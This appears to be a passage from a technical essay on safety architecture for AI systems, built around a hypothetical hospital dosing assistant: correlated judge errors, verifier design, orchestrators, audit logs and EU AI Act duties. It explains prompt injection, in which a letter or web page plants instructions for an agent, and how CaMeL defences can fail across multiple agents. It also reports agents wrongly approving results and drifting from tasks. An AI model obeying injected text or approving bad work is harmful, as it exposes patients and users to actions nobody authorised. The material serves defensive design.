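Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark those of other models. This judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself. It also marked right answers as wrong when its own were different, so it underrated stronger models. The hospital could expect both kinds of error if it had a second model calculate the dose itself and compare its answer with the first model's.

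Builders often use a panel of judges in the hope that agreement among them is strong evidence. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the judges had to choose the better of two responses. The main panel consisted of five models, each prompted in two ways, and the average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.206. Hossain and colleagues convert this to an effective number of independent judges:

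n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The panel's average error rate is about as uncertain as it would be with 3.5 independent judges. This result doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

A panel of three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, was much more accurate, with each judge right about 92% of the time. But they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones.

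Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones made the errors more independent but did not always make the verdicts more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was correct on 91.5% of the items, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On a second dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71% compared with 68%. A builder therefore has to test a panel's accuracy as well as how different its members are.

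A judge that works differently may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models on 5,003 judgements with two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing out any reasoning. The language models repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, whereas about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent. Passing a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the uncertainty cut-off chosen in hindsight.

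The human labels may explain part of this. On criteria with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human raters. Some of the shared errors might arise because the judges interpreted the scale similarly to each other but differently from the raters.

### A study that found little overlap

One result seems to contradict the others. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check whether research reports and the records of coding agents met stated requirements, using 2,458 cases labelled by human annotators. The mistakes of three strong models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) overlapped on average by only 16.1% for the reports and 20.6% for the coding records. Peng and colleagues concluded that strong verifiers tend to make different mistakes.

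Much of the contradiction disappears once we compare the measures. Suppose two judges each get 80 of 1,000 items wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 6 items. The table compares this case with one in which both are wrong on 48.

| Measure | Independent errors | 48 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors compared with chance | 1 time | 7.5 times |
| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.57 |
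| Share of one judge's errors that the other repeats | 8% | 60% |
| Items both got wrong, as a share of items either got wrong | 4% | 43% |

The last measure gives a fairly low figure even for judges whose errors are closely linked. If Peng and colleagues measured overlap in this way, independent verifiers as accurate as theirs would have had an overlap of about 4% for the reports and 7% for the coding records. The reported figures would then correspond to correlations of a little over 0.2, close to the correlation in Hossain and colleagues' main panel but well below the correlation among their three strong judges.

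The models' different tendencies probably explain some of the remaining gap. When checking coding records, GPT-5.4 often rejected work that met the requirement, while the other two models more often accepted work that didn't. These errors never coincide, because the first can only occur on good work and the second only on bad work. For the dosing assistant, the dangerous error is accepting a harmful dose. A strict verifier may therefore work well with a model that makes plausible mistakes, even if it is no more accurate overall than a lenient one.

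The first study, by Kim and colleagues, instead measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. We can't infer from that rate how often both are wrong. These figures can't replace testing the hospital's own model and checker together, but they make independent failure a poor starting assumption.

### A verifier simple enough to be perfect

In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby described a case in which one can legitimately multiply two probabilities. Their system has two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Channel A is complex and fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its intended use. Let p_B be the probability that it is not perfect.

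Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. A's failure on today's demand therefore has no bearing on it, and so

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The formula assumes that an imperfect channel B fails on every demand that defeats A, so the true probability may be lower. If the model proposes a harmful dose 1% of the time and there is a 2% chance that the checker is imperfect, the risk of an undetected harmful dose is at most one in 5,000.

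This avoids the problem of covariance, but p_B is difficult to estimate. It expresses how strongly the assessors believe in one particular design, so they can't find it by counting failures. Their beliefs about the two channels may also be wrong for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of which doses are harmful.

Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside a probability C that some shared misunderstanding makes both channels useless:

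P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If C is one in 1,000, the limit for the dosing assistant rises from one in 5,000 to about one in 830. Most of the estimated risk then comes from the shared misunderstanding, so simplifying the checker's code or proving more about it would hardly help.

The checker also has to be perfect at preventing harmful doses, not just at following its table. If it sometimes reads a wrong body weight, it is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the limit is 1%, the same as for the model alone. This also applies to a learned judge that is known to make errors, however rare they are. A small program with correct limits and its own reliable measurement of the patient's weight could much more plausibly be perfect. This is a strong reason to prefer a simple verifier when the task allows one.

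### What needs to be different

Some practitioners already try to keep the generator and its verifier apart. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners. One of them, an architect who works on telecommunications networks, said one AI system should write the code and another should write the guardrails that constrain it. He compared this to the rule that programmers shouldn't write the tests for their own code, because they would test what they had built instead of what they should have built.

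That is one interviewee's opinion, but the reasoning is sound. It probably doesn't go far enough, because programs written by different coding agents in different languages shared the circle error. Separate systems are useful only to the extent that they don't share causes of failure.

The most obvious of these is data. The hospital could have the checker take the patient's weight from a bedside scale while the model uses the weight on record. A large difference between the two would be a reason to call a pharmacist. This is less convenient than having one module supply the weight to every component, but it would catch most of the harmful doses that come from a wrong record. However, if the nurse copies the weight from the scale into the record, a faulty scale will still give both the model and the checker the wrong weight.

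A shared specification can also cause shared failures. In the coding-agent experiment, the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and some programs failed because they measured it differently from the reference program. Separate specifications help only if different people have thought them through. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which one person wrote specifications in three different languages, so their independence was "syntactic only". The pharmacist who sets the checker's limits should therefore work from the medical evidence rather than the document that the model's developers used.

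Training two learned components separately from the same model makes their errors partly independent, but less so than using different models. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model, changing only the random seed, and found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between their errors. The average between different models was 0.24. Asking one judge repeatedly provides even less independence. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain from repeated votes came from the first three to five, because further votes can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

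Developers who have never met can share misconceptions. In the 1986 experiment, faults made by a programmer with more than ten years of professional experience caused failures that were correlated with failures in the program of a student who had none. Exact copies of a program are even less independent. The first Ariane 5 rocket lost both guidance computers to the same software error.

Knight and Leveson suggested software engineers should stop relying on chance to make programs different. Hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them, and a hospital could do the same. It could list everything the model and the checker both depend on, such as the patient's weight, the kidney test and the units of each drug. Testers could then enter a wrong value for each item in turn and count how many of the resulting harmful doses the checker stops. A checker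 that misses 5% of harmful doses in ordinary testing might miss every one caused by a wrong body weight.

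## The orchestrator, and the complexity that coordination adds

The model and the checker also both rely on the orchestrator to fetch the patient's record. Suppose two patients on a ward need the same drug. The larger one has healthy kidneys and can tolerate 8 milligrams per hour, while the smaller one has weak kidneys and can tolerate only 3. The orchestrator fetches the larger patient's record for the smaller patient's infusion. The model proposes 6, a good dose for the patient in the record. The checker confirms that 6 is below the limit of 8, and the pump delivers twice what the smaller patient can tolerate.

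The model and the checker both worked correctly. Suppose the orchestrator fetches the wrong record for one dose in 1,000, and half of those doses harm the patient. This adds 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one harmful dose in 2,000, which doubles the original estimate to about one in 1,000. Even a perfect checker would only reduce the rate to one in 2,000.

### What the orchestrator decides

Choosing the record is one of several decisions that the orchestrator makes for each dose:

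| Decision | In the dosing assistant | Possible result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Fetch the record, propose, check, send to the pump | The pump receives a dose before the check finishes |
| Data | Which record the model and checker receive | The patient receives someone else's dose |
| Permissions | Which components can command the pump | The model bypasses the checker |
| Retries | How many proposals the model can make | The checker has more chances to miss a harmful dose |
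| Disagreement | Which weight to use if the record and the bedside scale differ | Both components use the wrong weight |
| Fallback | When to call a pharmacist or use a fixed low rate | The patient goes without the drug |

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds that an orchestrator may be able to override other components, and that its designers must decide whether it keeps its memory between rounds of work. In a hospital, retained memory is another way that one patient's data could affect another patient's dose.

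Designers can also give the orchestrator less power. In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator can decide that an action should happen, but a separate component decides whether to authorise it and, if so, carries it out. With this design, the dosing assistant's orchestrator could request a new dose, but only the software in front of the pump could approve it.

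### Voters and mode switches

Older safety-critical systems coordinate their components with much simpler logic. A voter compares the outputs of several channels. If three sensors report 5.0, 5.1 and 50, a voter that takes the middle value passes on 5.1 and ignores the faulty sensor. Mode-switching logic selects the active controller, as the decision module does in the Simplex architecture.

A voter handles disagreement, and mode-switching logic handles the fallback. Engineers usually settle the order of steps and the source of the data when they design the system. If they wire three sensors in an engine to one voter, the voter can't read another engine's sensors by mistake. The voter can still fail, so engineers keep it simple enough to analyse thoroughly, or use several voters.

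The dosing assistant's orchestrator has to pick one record out of thousands each time. Voting would not correct a wrong pick, because three models given the same wrong record would probably agree on the same wrong dose.

### Fixed logic and model-driven orchestration

The hospital could write the orchestrator as an ordinary program. If it allows three attempts, a case can end in four ways: the checker accepts the first, second or third proposal, or the case goes to a pharmacist. Testers can try all four, and an engineer can read the code that selects the record.

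A language model could instead choose each step. It might request a new kidney test because the last one is old, even if nobody had written a rule for that situation. But if it can choose among five actions at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million possible sequences. Testers can't try them all, and the model may choose differently when they rerun the same case.

Yu and colleagues combine the two approaches in an agent that answers questions about the carbon emissions of an investment portfolio and checks proposed trades against a fund's rules. A language model chooses the next step, and ordinary software does the calculations and enforces the controls. The orchestrator's code takes the figures for each calculation from earlier results, so the model can't supply them. If a trade breaks the rules, someone other than the person who submitted it has to approve it.

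Yu and colleagues ran seven questions three times each. Each run took 5 to 41 exchanges between components, depending mostly on the question. Repeated runs of the same question were similar, though one included an extra calculation. In four runs, the model's draft answer contained numbers that appeared in neither the question nor the retrieved results, and a programmed check sent the draft back for revision. The researchers also tried to breach the boundaries, for example with a forged login, and the controls stopped them.

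The system was built around these boundaries, so the tests show that engineers can enforce them but not that they are better than other ways of dividing the work. It was also a prototype with one language model and one subject. Still, the dosing assistant could use the same division. The model could decide whether to request a new kidney test, while fixed code attached the patient's identity to every request and sent every dose through the checker.

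### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Another weakness of a model-driven orchestrator is that it may follow instructions in a letter or web page it reads, even though they didn't come from the user. An attacker can plant such instructions deliberately, which security researchers call prompt injection. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents such text from determining the system's actions.

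Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose a pharmacist asks the system to find the kidney result in this morning's laboratory letter and send it to the duty doctor:

1. A planning model reads the pharmacist's request and a description of the available tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, extracts the result and sends it to the duty doctor.
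2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the letter and stores the text where the planning model can't see it.
3. The program gives the letter to a separate "quarantined" model, which has no access to tools. This model returns the kidney result, say 52.
4. The software keeps a record that the number came from the letter. Before sending it, the software checks a security policy, such as a rule that only staff treating the patient may receive test results.
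5. If the policy allows it, the software sends the result to the duty doctor.

The letter can affect what the program does only in ways the planning model allowed for. If the program includes a rule to call the pharmacist when the result is below 30, the letter determines whether that call happens. But the letter cannot add a new recipient or action, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the letter.

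CaMeL doesn't ensure that the data is right. The quarantined model could misread 52 as 25, or the letter could belong to another patient, and the program would still send the result.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that handle untrusted data. The simpler defences restrict the agent's tools, mark untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after that text. CaMeL completed somewhat fewer tasks, but the researchers describe the drop as comparatively modest.

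### Secure agents in an insecure system

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues studied several CaMeL agents working together. Suppose one agent reads the laboratory letter and asks a messaging agent to send a summary. The first agent treats the letter as untrusted data, but the messaging agent treats the whole request, including the summary, as trusted instructions. Text from the letter can then affect what the messaging agent does, even though both agents follow CaMeL's rules.

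The researchers demonstrated this failure in a working system. They also proved that it can affect almost any hierarchy of agents in which a tool returns untrusted data and agents can pass tool results to each other as ordinary text. Securing each agent therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system is secure. In Dijkstra's terms, the interface doesn't specify which parts of a message the receiver may treat as instructions.

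Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data separately. The planning model in the receiving agent receives only the instructions, and its program handles the data without passing it to that model. They compared the designs on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using five language models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

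The 0.2% figure is an average over a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't measure how often someone would succeed by aiming at this particular gap. The proof and the demonstration are better reasons to close the gap than the difference between 0.2% and zero. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the less secure designs, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any security policies like the one in step 4, so the results concern only whether untrusted data can change an agent's plan.

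### What separation saves and what it costs

Separation reduces how much one person has to understand at once, but each fix described so far adds something to the system, such as a second model, a data channel or an authorisation step.

The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of modules. If every module can communicate with every other, n modules have

n(n − 1) / 2

pairwise interfaces. The model, checker and orchestrator have three. With separate modules for the patient record, the log and the pump, there could be 15, and ten modules could have 45.

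If the other five modules of the dosing assistant communicate only through the orchestrator, the system needs five interfaces instead of 15. But the orchestrator then has to handle every format and every failure, and each message passes through one more component that can delay or corrupt it.

Answering one question in Yu and colleagues' system took 27 requests and replies in total. A portfolio manager who owned shares in four semiconductor companies asked for the portfolio's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to revenue) and which companies contributed most. The system checked the user's identity, looked up the definition of the measure, requested a figure for each company, combined the figures and checked the answer.

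The separation was useful here because the calculation service reported that it had no revenue figure for one company, and the final answer included a note that it covered only the other 80% of the portfolio. A single model might have guessed the missing number. But if each of the 27 exchanges independently went wrong once in 1,000 times, about 2.7% of such questions would involve at least one error. The components would catch some of these errors, but only with code that engineers have to write and test.

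Delay also matters. Yu and colleagues' system answered in less than a minute, which is fast enough for an investor but far too slow for a controller that must respond every 100 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues recommend running components separately only when they need different credentials, levels of trust or capacity, or when they change at different rates. Otherwise, developers can run them together and still keep their responsibilities separate in the code.

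### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in seven systems that divide work among several language models. Six expert annotators helped develop a list of 14 types of failure from detailed records of the agents' work. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the list to a larger collection of 1,642 records.

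The failures fell into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes (32.3% of failures), and inadequate checks of the result. Agents carried on when they should have asked for clarification in 6.8% of failures and drifted away from their task in 7.4%. They wrongly approved a result in 9.1% of failures and stopped too early in 6.2%.

We can't tell from these figures how many failures coordination caused. A single model can also drift from its task or approve a bad answer, and Cemri and colleagues' list doesn't separate these failures from ones that require several agents. Their models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are also old. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same list to compare three models on diagnostic investigations, and found consistently fewer failures with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Verification failures still strongly predicted whether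 the whole investigation would fail.

Some failures clearly come from the interface. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system in which a model must name the members of a team in a fixed format before they start work. With Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model, format errors accounted for 22% to 57% of the system's errors, depending on the benchmark. Such errors are easy to detect because the program stops, but *MAESTRO* (2026) found that incorrect multi-agent runs often finish without any error signal.

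The way agents communicate affects which mistakes they make. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents estimated probabilities. When the agents worked in sequence, the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. When the agents criticised each other's work, a correct minority adopted the majority's answer. These are single cases, so we can't tell from them how common either problem is. But a hospital that switched from a sequence of agents to a discussion might replace one type of error with another.

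### How errors spread under different coordination schemes

A simple calculation shows why a central check might help. Suppose five agents each collect one fact about a patient, each fact is wrong 1% of the time, and any wrong fact makes the dose wrong. If the errors are independent and nobody checks the facts, the dose is wrong with probability

1 − (1 − 0.01)^5 ≈ 4.9%

If an orchestrator catches 80% of the errors, each fact has a 0.2% chance of being wrong when the model uses it, and the overall probability of an error falls to about 1%. This calculation assumes that the orchestrator introduces no errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a probability model of this kind to prove that n unchecked agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent.

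In their study of scaling, Kim and colleagues tested coordination by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team, giving every arrangement the same tools and the same total reasoning budget. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six benchmarks covering web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, programming and computer administration. In total, they ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement.

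In the independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the peer teams, agents debated one another. The centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked the results, and the hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average turns | Coordination failures |
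|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | None |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | None |
| Peer | 47.7% | 26.1 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 12.4% |

On average, a centralised team took almost four times as many turns as a single agent to complete about the same share of tasks. Centralised teams made fewer errors of some kinds, such as failing to use information established earlier, which happened in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But more communication can also create new errors, as it did in the hybrid teams.

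The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused. They don't measure how often teams failed. Single agents failed on 53% of the tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of teams' failures to single agents' failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates give 1.18 for independent teams and almost exactly 1 for centralised ones. When the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor didn't significantly predict how well a team performed.

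The averages hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams completed 63% of the tasks and single agents 35%, because agents in a team could research different parts of a company at the same time. On Minecraft planning, centralised teams completed only 28%, compared with 57% for single agents. Each step in Minecraft depended on the one before, and the teams used much of their budget assigning jobs that a single agent could do immediately.

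Kim and colleagues found that teams rarely helped when a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the tasks. This was their most reliable result, and it also held in 94% of the model and benchmark combinations on the programming and computer administration tests, though those two benchmarks used only 20 tasks each. The fixed budget also put teams at a disadvantage, since a company might spend more on a team than on a single agent. When they later tested their predictions on newer models using the web-research benchmark, the ranking of the arrangements was reasonably consistent with the earlier results.

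Setting a dose is mostly sequential, because the model needs the record before it can propose a dose, and the checker needs the proposal. The results therefore give the hospital little reason to expect that adding agents would improve the model's proposals. They aren't evidence against a separate checker, because the benchmarks measured how many tasks the agents completed, whereas the hospital adds a checker to stop rare harmful doses.

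### When the orchestrator needs the same assurance as the verifier

On the web-research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers improved results more than a strong orchestrator did. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%. But a mistake in one case out of 1,000 would hardly change those scores, and it would double the rate of harmful doses in the example with the two patients, so the scores alone don't justify saving money on the orchestrator.

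The orchestrator needs the same assurance as the verifier for any harmful decision it could make that no other component would stop. In the original dosing assistant, that includes choosing the patient's record, because no later step checks that it belongs to the patient in the bed. It also includes running the checker on every dose and keeping the pump's password from the model. The safety function "stop any infusion above the limit" depends on all of these, so that function's integrity level applies to the code that performs them.

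The hospital could avoid applying this standard to the whole orchestrator by putting a small fixed program in front of the pump. The program would compare the patient's wristband with the identity attached to the dose and confirm that the checker approved the dose recently. If the comparison caught 99% of the wrong records, harmful doses from wrong records would fall from one in 2,000 doses to about one in 200,000. The comparison would still miss the error if a nurse scanned a spare wristband from the wrong patient's file, so the hospital would have to test how staff use the program.

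With that program in place and properly isolated, a language model could choose many of the other steps without being assured to the same level. It could still delay treatment by repeatedly requesting tests or retrying proposals. If a missed dose is dangerous, the program in front of the pump also needs a time limit and a safe fallback that works without the orchestrator. For some drugs a fixed low rate would be enough, but for others the only safe fallback may be a nurse who can reach the patient in time.

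## What separation lets an auditor see

Months after an infusion, an investigator may need to find out why a patient received 6 milligrams of a drug per hour. If the dosing assistant logged only what reached the pump, the investigator would know only the patient, the time and the dose rate. But because the dose passed through several components before reaching the pump, the hospital can also record what each one received and sent.

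### Two doses in the record

Suppose the drug's limit is 0.1 milligrams per hour for each kilogram of body weight. The table shows what a useful record might contain for two patients. The figures are invented, and doses are in milligrams per hour.

| Item recorded | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Weight 60 kg, measured that day | Weight 80 kg, measured 14 months earlier |
| Model version | 4.1 | 4.1 |
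| Proposal | 9, then 8, then 7 | 6 |
| Rule applied | Limit table 12: at most 6 | Limit table 12: at most 8 |
| Verdict | Rejected three times | Accepted |
| Override | Pharmacist set 5 | None |
| Dose delivered | 5 | 6 |

Patient B has lost weight since the last measurement and now weighs 50 kg. The limit should have been 5, so the checker wrongly accepted a harmful dose.

Both doses look ordinary in a log of final outputs. The investigator couldn't tell from it that the model proposed too much for patient A three times, or that a person chose the final dose. If the model began proposing high doses for many patients like A, the hospital might not notice, because the checker and the pharmacists would keep correcting them.

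If an auditor sees only patient B's final dose, the cause could be a skipped check, an outdated limit table, a pharmacist's override or a wrong weight. The fuller record makes a wrong weight the most likely explanation, but it can't confirm this because every component recorded the same 80 kg. The auditor needs evidence from outside the system, such as a weight that a nurse wrote on a paper chart.

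The log must also contain the weight the checker used, not just a link to the patient's file. If a nurse corrected the file to 50 kg the next day, the investigator would see that weight and wrongly conclude that the checker had failed to apply its limit.

### Reconstruction, faults, tests and responsibility

To reconstruct an event, an investigator puts the log entries in order, much as crash investigators did with data from the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The entries need a shared case number and timestamps from synchronized clocks. Each component should keep its own entry so that the investigator can see whether a message changed or disappeared between two components.

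Locating a fault also takes an experiment. An engineer could rerun patient B's case with a weight of 50 kg. If the model now proposes 3.5 and the checker rejects a dose of 6, both work properly when the weight is right. The fault might be the old weight, or the lack of a rule that rejects old weights. As with Dijkstra's blown fuse, the engineer can't choose between these explanations until someone states which component was supposed to check a measurement's age.

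*Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, recommends tracking how developers built the model too. It suggests giving each dataset and each training run its own identifier, so that an engineer can trace an unwanted output back to the training data.

Saved inputs also let engineers test one part alone. Before installing a stricter limit table, the hospital could run it on last year's proposals and see which verdicts change, without involving the model or any patient. But if the new table rejects a proposal that the old one accepted, engineers can't tell from the log what the model would have proposed next. They may also learn little about a newer model from last year's proposals.

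Responsibility is harder to read from a log. An auditor can use the entry for patient A to identify the pharmacist who set the dose, and the table's version number to find whoever approved the limits, but can't tell from either whose duty it was to weigh patient B. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and model versions don't capture. For example, "approved by pharmacist" doesn't show whether the pharmacist saw the date of the weight or had time to look for it.

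### When different suppliers own the parts

A hospital may write its own checker but rent the model from a vendor. The vendor might return only a dose and the model's product name, and might change the model or its hidden instructions without changing that name. The hospital would then have a complete record of its own part of the system but almost no information about how the model produced the dose. The vendor may have deleted its logs by the time someone investigates. If it kept them, it may be unable to match them to the hospital's cases because privacy rules prevented it from receiving the patient's identity.

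These gaps are easiest to close in the purchase contract. The hospital could require an exact version number with every proposal, a case number that both sides store, a minimum time for keeping logs, and access to retired versions for reruns. Because a language model's proposals vary, engineers may need several reruns to reproduce an error.

The EU's AI Act requires some of this record in *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

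For other systems, the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". It doesn't specify whether a dosing assistant must log rejected proposals. There is a good argument that it must, because a run of rejections is a sign of risk, but a manufacturer could argue that less logging is enough.

The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending law that took effect in July 2026.

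The dosing assistant would probably count as a medical device and so fall under the 2028 date, but the rules for devices may change before then. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), provides for limits on AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate European Commission proposal under which the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, expected the revision of the device rules to settle how they fit with the AI Act.

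### A medical system with separate records

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients but leaves diagnosis and treatment to a doctor. The system's separate records revealed something that its final outputs would have hidden.

One language-model agent asks the patient about symptoms and medical history. A guardrail agent checks each reply for individual medical advice before it reaches the patient, and can revise it up to three times. A third agent then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A supervising doctor later reads the transcript, the note and the draft, edits them if necessary, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

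Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians who worked under the same restriction. One group was 20 early-career primary care doctors, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one for g-AMIE and for both groups. The supervising doctors didn't know who had conducted each interview. Independent doctors then rated the transcripts, as well as the notes and messages before and after editing.

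| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality after supervision rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Message to patient approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

Supervising g-AMIE also took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

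Going by the percentages, the supervising doctors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnosis worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios and better in only four. For the two groups of clinicians, quality tended to rise after editing, although edits improved the diagnosis in only 12 of the early-career doctors' scenarios and 10 of the other group's. If Vedadi and colleagues had kept only the approved messages, they would have seen that g-AMIE did well with a supervisor, and they might have credited the supervisor.

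The doctors' review still consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and it often added advice to seek more urgent care, which the diagnosis ratings wouldn't reflect. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that regression towards the mean may have contributed, since a draft that is already good has more room to get worse. The doctors had no special training for the task, and they and the raters may have had different clinics in mind, with different tests available.

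The comparison between g-AMIE and the clinicians is weaker evidence. The study probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinions and had no training in doing so. Actors with scripted conditions played the patients. An automated rater scored the diagnoses in the second row of the table, and only one person judged whether each interview contained medical advice. Such judgements are uncertain. Three people who labelled turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed on only 80% of them. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which paid for the study.

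*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a later study, had AMIE interview 100 real patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. It also divided the work differently, with AMIE telling patients about possible diagnoses while a doctor watched every conversation live, ready to stop it. No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also already excluded emergencies and mental health complaints, and the interviews had no comparison group. The study supports further trials of AMIE, but it doesn't test whether a doctor who reviews the record afterwards would catch the same problems as one watching live.

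### When a label does not mean what it says

An auditor who reads "weight: 80 kg" knows what the number is supposed to mean. The meaning of an intermediate value in a learned model is less certain, even if the value has a clear label. For example, some driving systems output labelled pedestrians and lanes before computing a steering command.

Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines such a model as two functions, one after the other:

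ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

One module, g, estimates human-readable concepts ĉ from the input x, and a second, f, computes the final answer ŷ from those concepts alone. A doctor should be able to read the concepts to see why the model gave its answer, and correct a concept to change that answer.

Suppose the dosing model has a single concept, "weak kidneys", scored between 0 and 1. The right dose also depends on age, but the second function never receives it. If the developers train both functions together to get the dose right, the first may learn to score younger patients with weak kidneys at 0.91 and older ones at 0.97. The second can then learn to prescribe 4 milligrams per hour at 0.91 and 2 at 0.97.

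The label is accurate, since all these patients have weak kidneys. But an auditor who compared a younger patient with an older one would wrongly attribute the lower dose to worse kidneys rather than age. And if a doctor confirmed a younger patient's kidney disease and raised the score from 0.91 to 0.97, the dose would fall by half, although nothing about the patient had changed.

This is called concept leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) among the early papers on it. Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model's answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raised its score for the correct answer, "male", by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

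That paper detects leakage by comparing two simple classifiers, one trained on the concepts' true values and the other on the model's estimates of them. If the estimates predict the final answer better than the true values do, they must contain extra information. In the dosing example, the true value is "yes" for both the younger and the older patient, so it can't predict which of them gets 2 milligrams, but the scores 0.91 and 0.97 can. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure based on information theory, tested mostly on artificial data.

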